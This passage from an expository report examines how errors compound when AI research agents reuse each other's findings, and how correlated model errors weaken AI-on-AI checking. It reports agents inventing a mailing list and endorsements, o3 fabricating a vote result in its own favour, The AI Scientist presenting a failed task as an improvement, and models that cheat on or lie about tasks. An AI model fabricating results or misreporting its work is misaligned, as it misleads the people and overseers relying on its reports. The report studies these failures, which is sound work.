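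If the adoption chance is 0.3, each false finding leads to an average of only 0.9 others, and the error eventually dies out. Before it does, an average of nine later findings adopt it. An error that is expected to grow can also die out by luck. With three users per finding and an adoption chance of 0.5, there is a 24% chance that at some point nobody adopts the latest versions.

Whether an error spreads depends as much on how many users a finding has as on how careful each one is. In AgentRxiv, each laboratory read five earlier papers from the server, so the average paper in the run of 40 had between four and five readers. With five users per finding, an error spreads unless agents adopt it less than 20% of the time. Not every reader builds on a paper, so the real number of users was lower. But some papers have far more readers than others. If the search returns a paper to 30 laboratories,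 an error in it spreads unless they adopt it less than about 3% of the time.

With three users per finding and an adoption chance of 0.5, the branching count gives about 24 users of the false finding and its descendants after four generations. If each reuse has a 10% chance of exposing the error, as in the earlier example, and the numbers stay close to their averages, the chance that at least one user has exposed it is about 92%. By then about 12 findings have adopted the error. That is a decent outcome if the warning reaches all 12, but the branching count does not include warnings.

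It also treats every adoption of the false finding as equally harmful, although a later finding might use it only for a minor comparison. Like the earlier example, it assumes that the users decide independently.

### Wrong labels in protein databases

Protein databases offer a much longer record of automated reuse. Finding the order of a protein's building blocks, called sequencing, is quick, but finding out what the protein does takes experiments, which nobody has done for most proteins. Instead, a program looks for a similar sequence that already has a label and copies that label to the new entry. Later programs may then copy the label from that entry.

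A 2002 paper, *Percolation of annotation errors in a database of protein sequences*, modelled what happens when the first label is wrong. Gilks and Audit, who applied the theory to databases with several levels, warn that copying leads to chains of wrong labels. In models of this kind, errors can seriously degrade a database if it starts with enough of them.

Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, added errors to a database at known rates, measured how much the predictions got worse, and used this to work out how many errors were already there. They estimated that 49% of the labels based on sequence similarity were wrong, compared with 13% to 18% of the others.

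Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) measured the errors more directly in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*. They checked 7,255 database entries labelled as belonging to one of 37 families of enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) that experiments had already described well. In three large databases that relied mostly on automatic labelling, average error rates for the six broader groups of enzymes ranged from 3% to 63%. In Swiss-Prot, where human curators review the entries, the rate was close to zero for most families.

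The share of wrong labels also grew, from almost none of the entries submitted to the largest database in 1993 to about 40% of those submitted in 2005. Biologists' tools for predicting function improved over the same period.

Copying probably explains part of this rise. Schnoes and colleagues mapped the entries by similarity and date, and found that an early mislabelled protein was often followed in later years by similar proteins with the same wrong label. In one case, a protein was labelled as one enzyme although its sequence matched another, and 11 very similar entries had the same mistake. But the records don't show where each label came from. One program could have made the same mistake on all 12 proteins without copying any labels. The sequences submitted in later years may also have been harder to label.

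The test families were difficult cases because each belongs to a group of related enzymes that carry out different reactions. Of the wrong labels, 85% named a specific reaction when the evidence showed only that the protein belonged to the broader group. Error rates are probably lower for proteins whose close relatives all have the same function.

Wrong labels also tended to stay. When Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the wrong entries, 107 still had the same label, three had a correct one, and one had no label for its function. This is the nearest thing to a measured δ for errors that matter, and it is close to zero, as it was for the codeword, but for a different reason. Few of these entries were revisited, and only the original submitters could change them.

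#### Labels that reveal copying

Occasionally a mistake is so odd that copying is the only sensible explanation. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* reports that 99 protein entries contain the word "Putaitve", a misspelling of "putative". Of these, 62 fall into eight families of similar proteins, as we would expect if programs copied the text between similar entries. Much like the codeword, the typo shows that text moves between entries automatically, but it does no harm, so it can't show how often a false claim about function would spread the same way.

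In at least one case, reuse exposed a wrong label. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes a program that assigns enzymes to classes by comparing them with labelled ones. The program gave one protein a different class from the one listed in the database, with a stated probability of 1. The researchers traced this prediction to a very similar protein, read the original publication on that protein, and found that its database label was wrong. After they corrected the label, the program classified the first protein correctly.

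The error came to light because the wrong label changed a result, the result conflicted with another record, and somebody had the time and the documents to find out why. If the first protein had been new and unlabeled, there would have been no conflict, and the program would have added a second wrong label without flagging any doubt.

#### Predictions by machine learning

Newer programs predict a protein's label after learning from hundreds of thousands of labelled proteins, rather than copying the label from one entry. One of these programs, DeepECTransformer, proposed functions for more than 450 poorly understood proteins of the bacterium *E. coli*. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) checked 453 of these predictions by hand and found that 245 (54%) conflicted with existing evidence. Another 166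 were correct, but nearly all repeated a known function or gave a vaguer version of one, and only three were missing from the main database. The researchers could not settle the remaining 42.

More than half of the wrong predictions (126) repeated the same few labels for unrelated proteins. For example, the program labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, although none resembled that family and experiments had already shown that eight had other functions. The researchers think the program defaults to labels that are common in its training data. The program also labelled one protein as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance *E. coli* doesn't produce.

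An experiment had even seemed to confirm one of the wrong predictions. The protein YciO carried out the predicted reaction in a test tube, but at less than a ten-thousandth of the rate of the enzyme known to do it. Earlier experiments in living cells had also shown that YciO doesn't have that role. A later user who saw only "predicted by the model and confirmed in the laboratory" would have had good reason to trust the prediction.

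These errors are mostly new rather than inherited. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues did not trace any of them to a wrong label in the training data, though they checked only one program on one species. If a database accepted all 453 predictions, it would gain 245 labels that conflict with the evidence, and other programs could copy them to similar proteins in thousands of other species. These errors would also be harder to trace than inherited ones, since no single entry is the source.

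### One wrong title in 16 papers

References in scientific papers show how hard it can be to tell copying from a shared source. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. After a month of manual checking, they confirmed that 739 references were invalid, and most of these pointed to works that nobody could find.

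One invalid reference appeared in 16 papers. It cited AugMix, a real paper on making image classifiers more robust, under the wrong title, "a simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". Google Scholar listed 220 citations to the wrong title.

The 16 groups of authors may all have gotten the wrong title from the same source, without copying from one another. Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions, returned that title. Repairing the button would stop new copies from that source, but it would not stop an error that spreads from paper to paper, because every copy is a new source.

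A survey of 94 researchers in the same study suggests that taking references from a shared source is more common than copying them from other papers. About 73% of those who answered said they mostly used Google Scholar's cite button, and about 5% copied references from other papers. The study did trace one clear chain, in which a paper at a leading conference gave faulty details for a reference and later papers repeated them.

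It is also unknown how much of this copying people did and how much AI did. The share of papers with an invalid reference was about 0.9% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.6% in 2025, as AI writing tools spread. However, Xu and colleagues could not attribute individual cases to AI, and 41.5% of the researchers surveyed admitted pasting references without checking them. People were copying faulty references long before language models existed. The AugMix error is harmless to the science, since a reader who searches for the first word of the title will find the right paper. Its 16 appearances show how little researchers check references, but they are weak evidence about how false results spread.

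### An invented mailing list

The AI Village is a public experiment in which several AI agents pursue a shared goal, each with its own computer and memory, and talk in a group chat. In June 2025, four of them were organising an event in San Francisco. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* describes how one agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a mailing list of 93 people and told another, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look it up. Sonnet thought it was being told to create a file, and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name.

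All four agents then searched for the list for four days, even though several people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. Eventually the agents accepted that there was no list.

In the model's terms, β was high and δ was low but not zero. AI Village notes that the other agents tended to take o3's claims at face value and write them into their memories, which they read again in later sessions. This kind of claim is also hard to refute by acting on it. Each failed search for the list could mean the agents had looked in the wrong place, and the empty file may even have looked like evidence for the claim.

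A claim can also change as it spreads, which the codeword experiment could not detect because it counted only exact copies. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a later case in which the agents promoted a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Heifer International, a charity, turned it down in separate replies to two of the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The claim grew over dozens of emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that the charity was deploying the tool globally. Opus had received one of the rejections itself, and its memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet's version.

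Sonnet's false report doesn't explain all of the false claims, though. When the agents later promoted a puzzle game, with no such report to mislead them, most were inventing users and endorsements within five or ten emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, sent seven accurate emails about the game. Some of what looks like an error spreading between agents may be several agents exaggerating in the same way, because exaggeration suits a sales email.

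These are anecdotes about models from 2025, and the people who run the project presumably picked the most striking ones. Nobody counted how many invented facts the other agents ignored or corrected, but they corrected at least one. When users asked for the results of a vote on whether o3 should remain the leader, o3 made up a result in its own favour. Claude Sonnet 3.7 checked the votes and reported that 9 of the 13 were against o3. It could do this because the votes existed, unlike the mailing list.

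## Why many AI checks may not be independent

The estimate that 20 reuses would expose an error 88% of the time, at 10% each, holds only if the agents' misses are independent. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French institute Inria, argues that AI agents don't meet this condition. The argument has four steps:

1. Science corrects its mistakes because the people who check results are largely independent of the people who produce them. They have different equipment, training and incentives.
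2. The errors of human scientists are therefore largely uncorrelated, and a mistake in one laboratory shows up as a conflict with results from another.
3. In a fully automated pipeline, the agents that propose hypotheses, design experiments, analyse data and validate results all share the same models, training data and blind spots.
4. A bias that enters at the start therefore meets a checker with the same bias, and a replication by AI is only an echo of the original.

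Jeannot expects two other things to make this worse: AI will produce far more results than people can replicate, and developers will train later models on those results. A flawed result may then influence which hypotheses the next generation of agents proposes. The essay includes no measurements of shared errors, but other researchers have measured them in both people and AI.

### Shared mistakes among people

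Jeannot overstates how independent human scientists are. Elsewhere in the essay, he says AI has the advantage of lacking the confirmation biases that lead whole communities to miss promising directions. A community can only do that if many of its members make the same mistake. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. They had little evidence for it and gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

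Software engineers directly tested whether human errors are independent. In the 1980s, some hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately. All the versions would run together, and the system would follow the majority. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its flaps. The method works well if the versions fail on different inputs.

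For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs.

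Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which can give wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. Programs from both universities had the shared faults, and so did the program by the student with the most experience of this kind of software.

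People who work separately on the same problem can therefore make the same mistakes. This doesn't undermine Jeannot's conclusion, which requires only that human errors be less correlated than those of AI agents.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) reran the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the original specification with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. When these programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened about 115 times.

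The ratio is lower than for the students, but it is a poor measure of how alike the agents were, because it counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or 20. Only 21 of the agents' programs ever failed. Of the 210 pairs of these, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, so 16 of the 21 programs must have failed on the same set of inputs. Many made the same geometrical mistake. The programs were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these used the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest one that contains them.

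This is a problem for the maths prompt in the 20-reuse example, where the false gain came to light because some agents wrote their own scoring program and got a different score. If 16 agents independently write the original program's bug, they will all reproduce the false gain, and their results will look like 16 separate confirmations. But the experiment covers only one small program, and its specification has a few conditions that are unusually easy to get wrong.

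### How often models make the same mistake

The largest comparison of AI mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more models but simpler tasks. It uses the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it considers only the questions both got wrong, since two good models agree on most questions simply by being right. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average.

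We would expect some of that agreement by chance. Each of these questions had three wrong options, so two models that each picked a wrong option at random would match one time in three. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, most questions had ten options, so the chance rate was only 12.7%. The models matched 42.3% of the time.

With a 60% match rate, an agent that checks another's wrong answer and is wrong itself will usually confirm the mistake. In the other 40% of cases, the answers differ, which at least shows that something is wrong.

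More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. On the 71-model leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in the accuracy of either model in a pair was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more matching wrong answers, compared with only 2.2 points for a shared developer. On the larger leaderboard, where the models varied more, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 points more and a shared architecture with 7.6.

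The chance rate is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people answering independently would probably also match more than a third of the time. Models also sometimes agree because they are right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions were rare in a test of over 12,000, but when every model contradicts a published result, the result may be wrong.

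Shared mistakes also affect how one model judges another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models are. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The result is 0 for unrelated models and above 0 for models that make similar mistakes.

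Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). The researchers also compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. They did not show that similarity causes the higher marks, but the pattern is worrying for a forum where agents review each other's findings.

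These models are all old, and choosing from given options is not much like research. More recent measurements on open-ended tasks also show shared errors. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. They combined the programs by majority vote and compared the improvement with what independent failures would have given. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the possible gain. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

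*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, part of its error varied randomly between answers, so averaging would remove it. The part that stayed the same was largely shared across models. Two models' average errors on a question correlated at 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 by measures less sensitive to extreme questions. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce such a correlation, but an audit found possible mistakes in only 5.5% of the questions, and removing those questions made little difference.

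None of these studies measures how often different agents miss the same error in a research finding. The overlap may be smaller there. Different runs that looked for serious errors in published papers seldom found the same ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed twice as many AI-written papers as GPT-6 Astra did when both judged the same set. However, the two models could disagree about which papers pass and still miss some of the same errors every time.

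### Twenty reuses that are not independent

Suppose some errors are easy for most agents to expose, and others are nearly impossible because the agents all look in the same places. The standard model for this is the beta-binomial. It draws one chance of exposure for each error from a distribution that averages 10%. Every agent that reuses the finding then has that same chance of exposing the error, independently of the other agents.

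The correlation between agents depends on how much the chance of exposure varies from error to error. If the correlation is 0, every error has a 10% chance of exposure per reuse, which gives the 88% for 20 reuses. If the correlation is 1, every agent exposes the same 10% of errors and misses the rest, so 20 reuses expose no more errors than one.

Now take a correlation of 0.5. About 62% of errors then have less than a 1% chance of exposure per reuse, and about 8% have more than a 50% chance. One agent's miss is now evidence that the error is a hard one. The first agent has a 10% chance of exposing it. If it fails, the second has a 5% chance, and if both fail, the third has 3.3%. After n misses, the next agent's chance is 10% divided by n + 1, so the twentieth agent has a chance of only 0.5%. The chance that all 20 miss is

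0.90 × 0.95 × 0.967 × … × 0.995 ≈ 69%

and the chance that any reuse exposes the error falls from about 88% to about 31%.

| Correlation between reuses | At least one exposure in 20 reuses | At least one exposure in 200 reuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 49% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 45% |

At a correlation of 0.5, an average of two in 20 reuses still expose the error, but these exposures are concentrated in 31% of errors. Each of those is exposed by six or seven agents on average, while the other 69% get through all 20 reuses. More reuse helps much less than it would with independent agents. Going from 20 to 200 reuses raises the chance that at least one agent exposes the error only from 31% to 45%.

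The result also depends on how the chance of exposure varies across errors. Suppose that no agent can expose 82% of errors, and that the rest have a 55% chance of being exposed each time they are reused. The average is still 10% and the correlation still 0.5, but the chance that an error is ever exposed stays at or below 18%, however many times it is reused.

The 0.5 is an illustration, and nobody has measured the true value for agents that reuse findings. The closest published number is from *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), in which an automatic checker marked eight answers from one small model to each maths question. The checker's mistakes on the eight answers correlated at 0.53, so the eight marks carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Separate agents' mistakes are probably less correlated than a single checker's, but even a correlation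 of 0.1 would leave a third of errors unexposed after 20 reuses.

### Where the dependence comes from

#### Shared training

Developers train most models on much the same public text and then adjust them with similar kinds of human feedback. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests both as reasons why GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made similar mistakes when they forecast 568 events from the prediction site Metaculus. The errors of any two models correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

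The gap is probably smaller than this suggests. Spiro measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Two forecasters who both say 50% for every event will have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. The human range also comes from separate research. However, all three models overestimated how often events would happen, which does look like a common bias.

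Spiro also compared the models' errors with people's across five subjects, including economics and health. The pattern of human errors from before ChatGPT existed resembled the models' pattern (a correlation of 0.87), so the models may have learned biases that people already had, though five subjects are too few to settle this. If the models did learn these biases from people, adding human reviewers would help less than expected, because they would tend to overlook some of the same things.

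#### Shared methods and code

Agents can also share mistakes because they use the same tools. In the study of the automatic checker, the checker's mistakes were nearly independent when answers differed only in formatting, such as a unit after the number. They correlated at 0.38 to 0.69 when it had to interpret fractions, square roots, intervals or very large numbers. A program that misreads fractions in one answer will tend to misread them in others. In the maths-prompt example, half of the agents copied the faulty scoring program, and using more varied models would not have helped them notice the fault.

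Shared assumptions can have the same effect. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, imagine ten papers by AI agents that each give evidence that the next model won't secretly work against its developers. Together the papers would be strong evidence if they were independent, but all ten may rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten fail. A reader who checks each paper separately could find nothing wrong with any of them. Some links between papers are easy to see, such as a shared technique, but others may be unknown to everyone.

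#### Shared evidence

A capable reviewer that uses a different model from the author can still miss an error if it sees only what the author chose to record. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, point out that reviewer agents in automated research systems often read the same record of evidence as the agent that wrote the paper. These reviewers can check whether the paper matches the record, but not whether the record is right or complete.

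For example, The AI Scientist, an early research agent, was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Its new method improved accuracy but required more computation, so the agent failed at its task. Its paper still presented the result as an improvement in training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. The system's automatic reviewer compared the methods with the results, which matched, but did not compare the results with the original goal.

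Rasheed and colleagues don't count how often this happens. The best evidence that it matters is a test by Luo and colleagues, in which the same model got much better at spotting flawed projects when it had the code and logs as well as the paper. The gain therefore came entirely from the code and logs.

#### Training to look correct

Developers train AI agents partly on people's approval of their work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this training discourages the errors reviewers catch but not the ones they miss, and even rewards missed errors that make the work look better. As a result, the remaining errors are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

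Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, 74 in total. If training removes exactly the errors they caught, 8 obvious and 18 subtle ones remain. Reviewers will now catch about 9 of these 26, or 35%, down from 74%. The agent makes far fewer errors, but a review that finds none is now much weaker evidence that its work is correct.

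In this example, training still does more good than harm, since the errors that get past review fall from 26 to 17. Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents will learn to make new errors that are harder to spot. They also expect some AI mistakes to look unlike human ones, so experienced reviewers may not recognise them. They support the argument with examples of current models that cheat on impossible tasks or lie about them, but have not measured whether training makes the remaining errors harder to find.

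Knight and Leveson suggested a similar process as one explanation for the faults that human programmers shared. Compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, any filter will tend to make the surviving errors more alike, whether people or machines apply it. Agent Laboratory, for example, keeps the drafts that a language model grades highest, so the errors in its finished papers will tend to be ones that this grader misses. Agents that run on similar models will probably miss many of the same errors when they read these papers.

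Bowkis and colleagues accept that later research often exposes mistakes that reviewers missed, especially in fields like physics where hypotheses are easy to test. But they are concerned about AI safety research, where one mistake could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anybody notices the mistake.

### Ways to make checks more independent

#### Using different models

Having one developer's model check another's work helps, but less than one would hope. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, mixing models raised the benefit of voting from under 30% to about 44% of what independence would give. In the rerun of Knight and Leveson's experiment, 65% of the pairs of faulty programs from the same coding tool failed identically, as did 55% of the pairs from different tools.

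Ron and colleagues are still optimistic about voting. When they combined the programs in every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. However, much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, about as often as a single program with the common fault, because at least two of their members had that fault.

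A majority vote can also override a model that has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

The last figure matters for reuse because a single agent can expose an error. But an agent that disagrees with 14 others is usually wrong, and someone has to check the evidence to find out whether it is. The calculation for 20 reuses treats any exposure as enough, which holds only if other agents take a lone objection seriously.

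#### Using different methods

Two checks could also take different routes to the answer. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this by having models turn descriptions of programs into precise logical specifications, either twice in one formal language or once in each of two very different ones. When both specifications were wrong, the researchers checked whether they were wrong in the same way. The rate of identical errors fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of problems when the languages differed, and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another.

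That is a real improvement, but most of the overlap remained on the first set. Nogueira and colleagues found that the choice of programming language or prompt mattered much less than the choice of model. An agent that misunderstands a problem may repeat the same misunderstanding when it writes a solution in another language. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for ways all the copies of a backup system could fail together and change the designs to prevent them, rather than relying on chance to make the copies different. A platform for research agents could similarly require checks to use another dataset or another kind of analysis, but none of these studies tested such a rule.

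Agents and scientists who take advice from the same AI may drift towards the same methods. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates 100 scientists who each make 20 yes-or-no choices about how to do a piece of research. The value of each choice depends on some of the others. In each round, a scientist can copy a more successful colleague, try changing one choice within their own expertise, or ask an AI. The AI can advise on only ten of the choices, and it tells everyone to copy those ten from whoever is currently doing best.

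On average, the AI reduced the variety of approaches by 25%. Its advice still helped when the problem split neatly into a part the AI could handle and a part it couldn't, especially if scientists had narrow expertise and asked it only some of the time. When the two parts depended strongly on each other, the advice was useless at best and harmful when scientists relied on it heavily. Communities with broad expertise often progressed faster at first but ended up with worse solutions than they would have found without the AI, because everyone settled on the same approach too early.

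Fazelpour and colleagues also tried two remedies. In one, the AI picked its recommendation at random from the top tenth of scientists, which helped only when the problem split neatly into parts. In the other, the AI looked at each scientist's situation and suggested the single change that would help them most. This worked on more kinds of problems and, when scientists used it sparingly, kept as much variety as having no AI.

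The simulation models how scientists find good methods, not how they catch errors, and its assumptions favour the AI. Every scientist can see exactly how good an approach is and adopts advice only if it helps, so false advice never spreads. The personalised AI also has information about which change is best. Real agents don't have this information, and they may well lose variety without noticing that the advice was bad.

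#### Tools that don't rely on a model's judgement

A proof checker or a laboratory measurement doesn't learn from the same text as the agents, so it can contradict all of them at once. Such checks are the most promising answer to Jeannot, who also regards contact with nature as the ultimate check. But a tool that doesn't use a language model isn't automatically independent of the error. It can repeat the same mistake, as the study of the automatic checker shows, and an agent still chooses what to run it on.

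#### More search per check

A platform could put more effort into each check instead of adding more checks, for instance by letting an agent make several attempts, read more sources or rerun more of the code. In the beta-binomial example, this is a better use of resources. With a correlation of 0.5, raising each reuse's chance of exposing the error from 10% to 30% would increase the chance that at least one of 20 reuses exposes it from 31% to 69%. With 200 reuses that each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one exposing the error would be only 45%.

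Whether extra effort raises the chance this much depends on what the agent does with it. Asking the same model the same question again may achieve nothing. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, without the passages they referred to. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, so a hundred more attempts would hardly have helped. Repetition had the same limit with small models' estimates, removing the random part of the error but not the part the estimates had in common.

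Repeated attempts are more promising for finding errors in a long paper, since different runs tend to find different errors. But this evidence comes from weak models, and most of the errors they missed may have been ones that rereading could not reveal.

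## What experiments, proofs and running code add

AI checkers can share mistakes that survive any number of reviews, but an experiment can still expose these mistakes because it measures the world and doesn't rely on a model's judgement. Most AI research agents don't control laboratory equipment. They use faster tests, such as a program's output, a benchmark score or, in mathematics, software that checks proofs. These tests don't measure the world directly, but each can contradict a claim that every model involved has accepted.

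In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that a field is harder to automate when wrong claims are slow and expensive to detect. In mathematics, a proof checker accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. In materials science, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a rough indication of whether a new material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result. The table lists five kinds of check in roughly this order.

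| Check | What it can catch | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A step that doesn't follow | A formal statement that differs from the intended one, and mistakes in the written proof |
| Program's output | Code that crashes or gives an impossible answer | Code that runs but does something other than what the paper describes |
| Benchmark score | A method that doesn't raise the score | A method that raises the score for the wrong reason |
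| Simulation | A claim that conflicts with the simulated physics | Errors in the physics, and effects the simulation leaves out |
| Laboratory measurement | A prediction that the sample contradicts | Data that the experimenter misreads |

The checks lower in the table are slower and easier to misread, but they test more of what scientific claims are usually about.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes a theorem as a formal statement, then writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true unless the kernel has a bug (Lean's has had at least one). A reader still has to check whether the formal statement means what the paper says.

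Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can differ from the intended one. Someone might write that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept the statement but never a proof of it, so the mistake would come to light. It would be worse to accidentally add a condition that no numbers satisfy, because the theorem would then cover no cases and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

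A Lean expert can usually spot such slips in a short statement, but some statements are very long. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, the definitions needed to understand the statement fill about 5,600 lines, most of them AI-generated, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. If the code had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove.

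Reuse tests earlier work unusually well in this case. An agent trying to prove a hard theorem from a definition will usually fail if the definition is too narrow, but it won't fail if the definition is too loose, because a list that accidentally covers every group makes the theorem easy.

#### What the code leaves out

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more. An agent that assumes Lean has checked the main result whenever a paper comes with Lean code would be wrong about 13% of the time.

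Even when the written and formal versions state the same main theorem, their proofs may differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. The check therefore succeeded although the written proof was wrong.

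Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of the input. The closest Lean version needs five, so it is a weaker result, and its proof is different. They don't say that the paper's lemma is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem. An agent can therefore build on the theorem with confidence, but if it uses the paper's version of the lemma, it relies on an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

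Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can, in general, resolve the ambiguities in written mathematics. This rules out a perfect translator, but it doesn't show how often translators go wrong in practice. Their examples don't give an error rate either, because they came from a search for mismatches.

The papers without Lean code provide a small case of an error compounding. OpenAI retracted three of them within a day of release. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reports that a wrong sign had carried through two other proofs that depended on it. Xena confirms the retractions and the sign error but doesn't describe how the papers were linked. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026, a catalogue of the release).

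A Lean proof would have stopped this error. A written proof can cite a lemma from another paper without proving it, but a complete Lean proof has to contain or import a proof of everything it uses. If the lemma is false, there is no proof to import. An agent could still assume the lemma as an extra axiom, but other agents can easily detect this because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem.

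#### The Fourier transform in October and November

Work on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, shows how quickly one AI result can follow another when proofs can be checked. The standard algorithm since 1965, the fast Fourier transform, needs about N log N operations for N samples. Nobody knew whether the log N factor was necessary.

The October release included a very slightly faster algorithm. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives its running time as roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999. On 24 November OpenAI determined the minimum number of operations for linear circuits, a standard model that counts only weighted sums of two values. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) gives this minimum as N times the square root of log N, up to an arbitrarily small extra power of the logarithm. For a million samples, the factor multiplying N falls from about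 20 to about 4.5.

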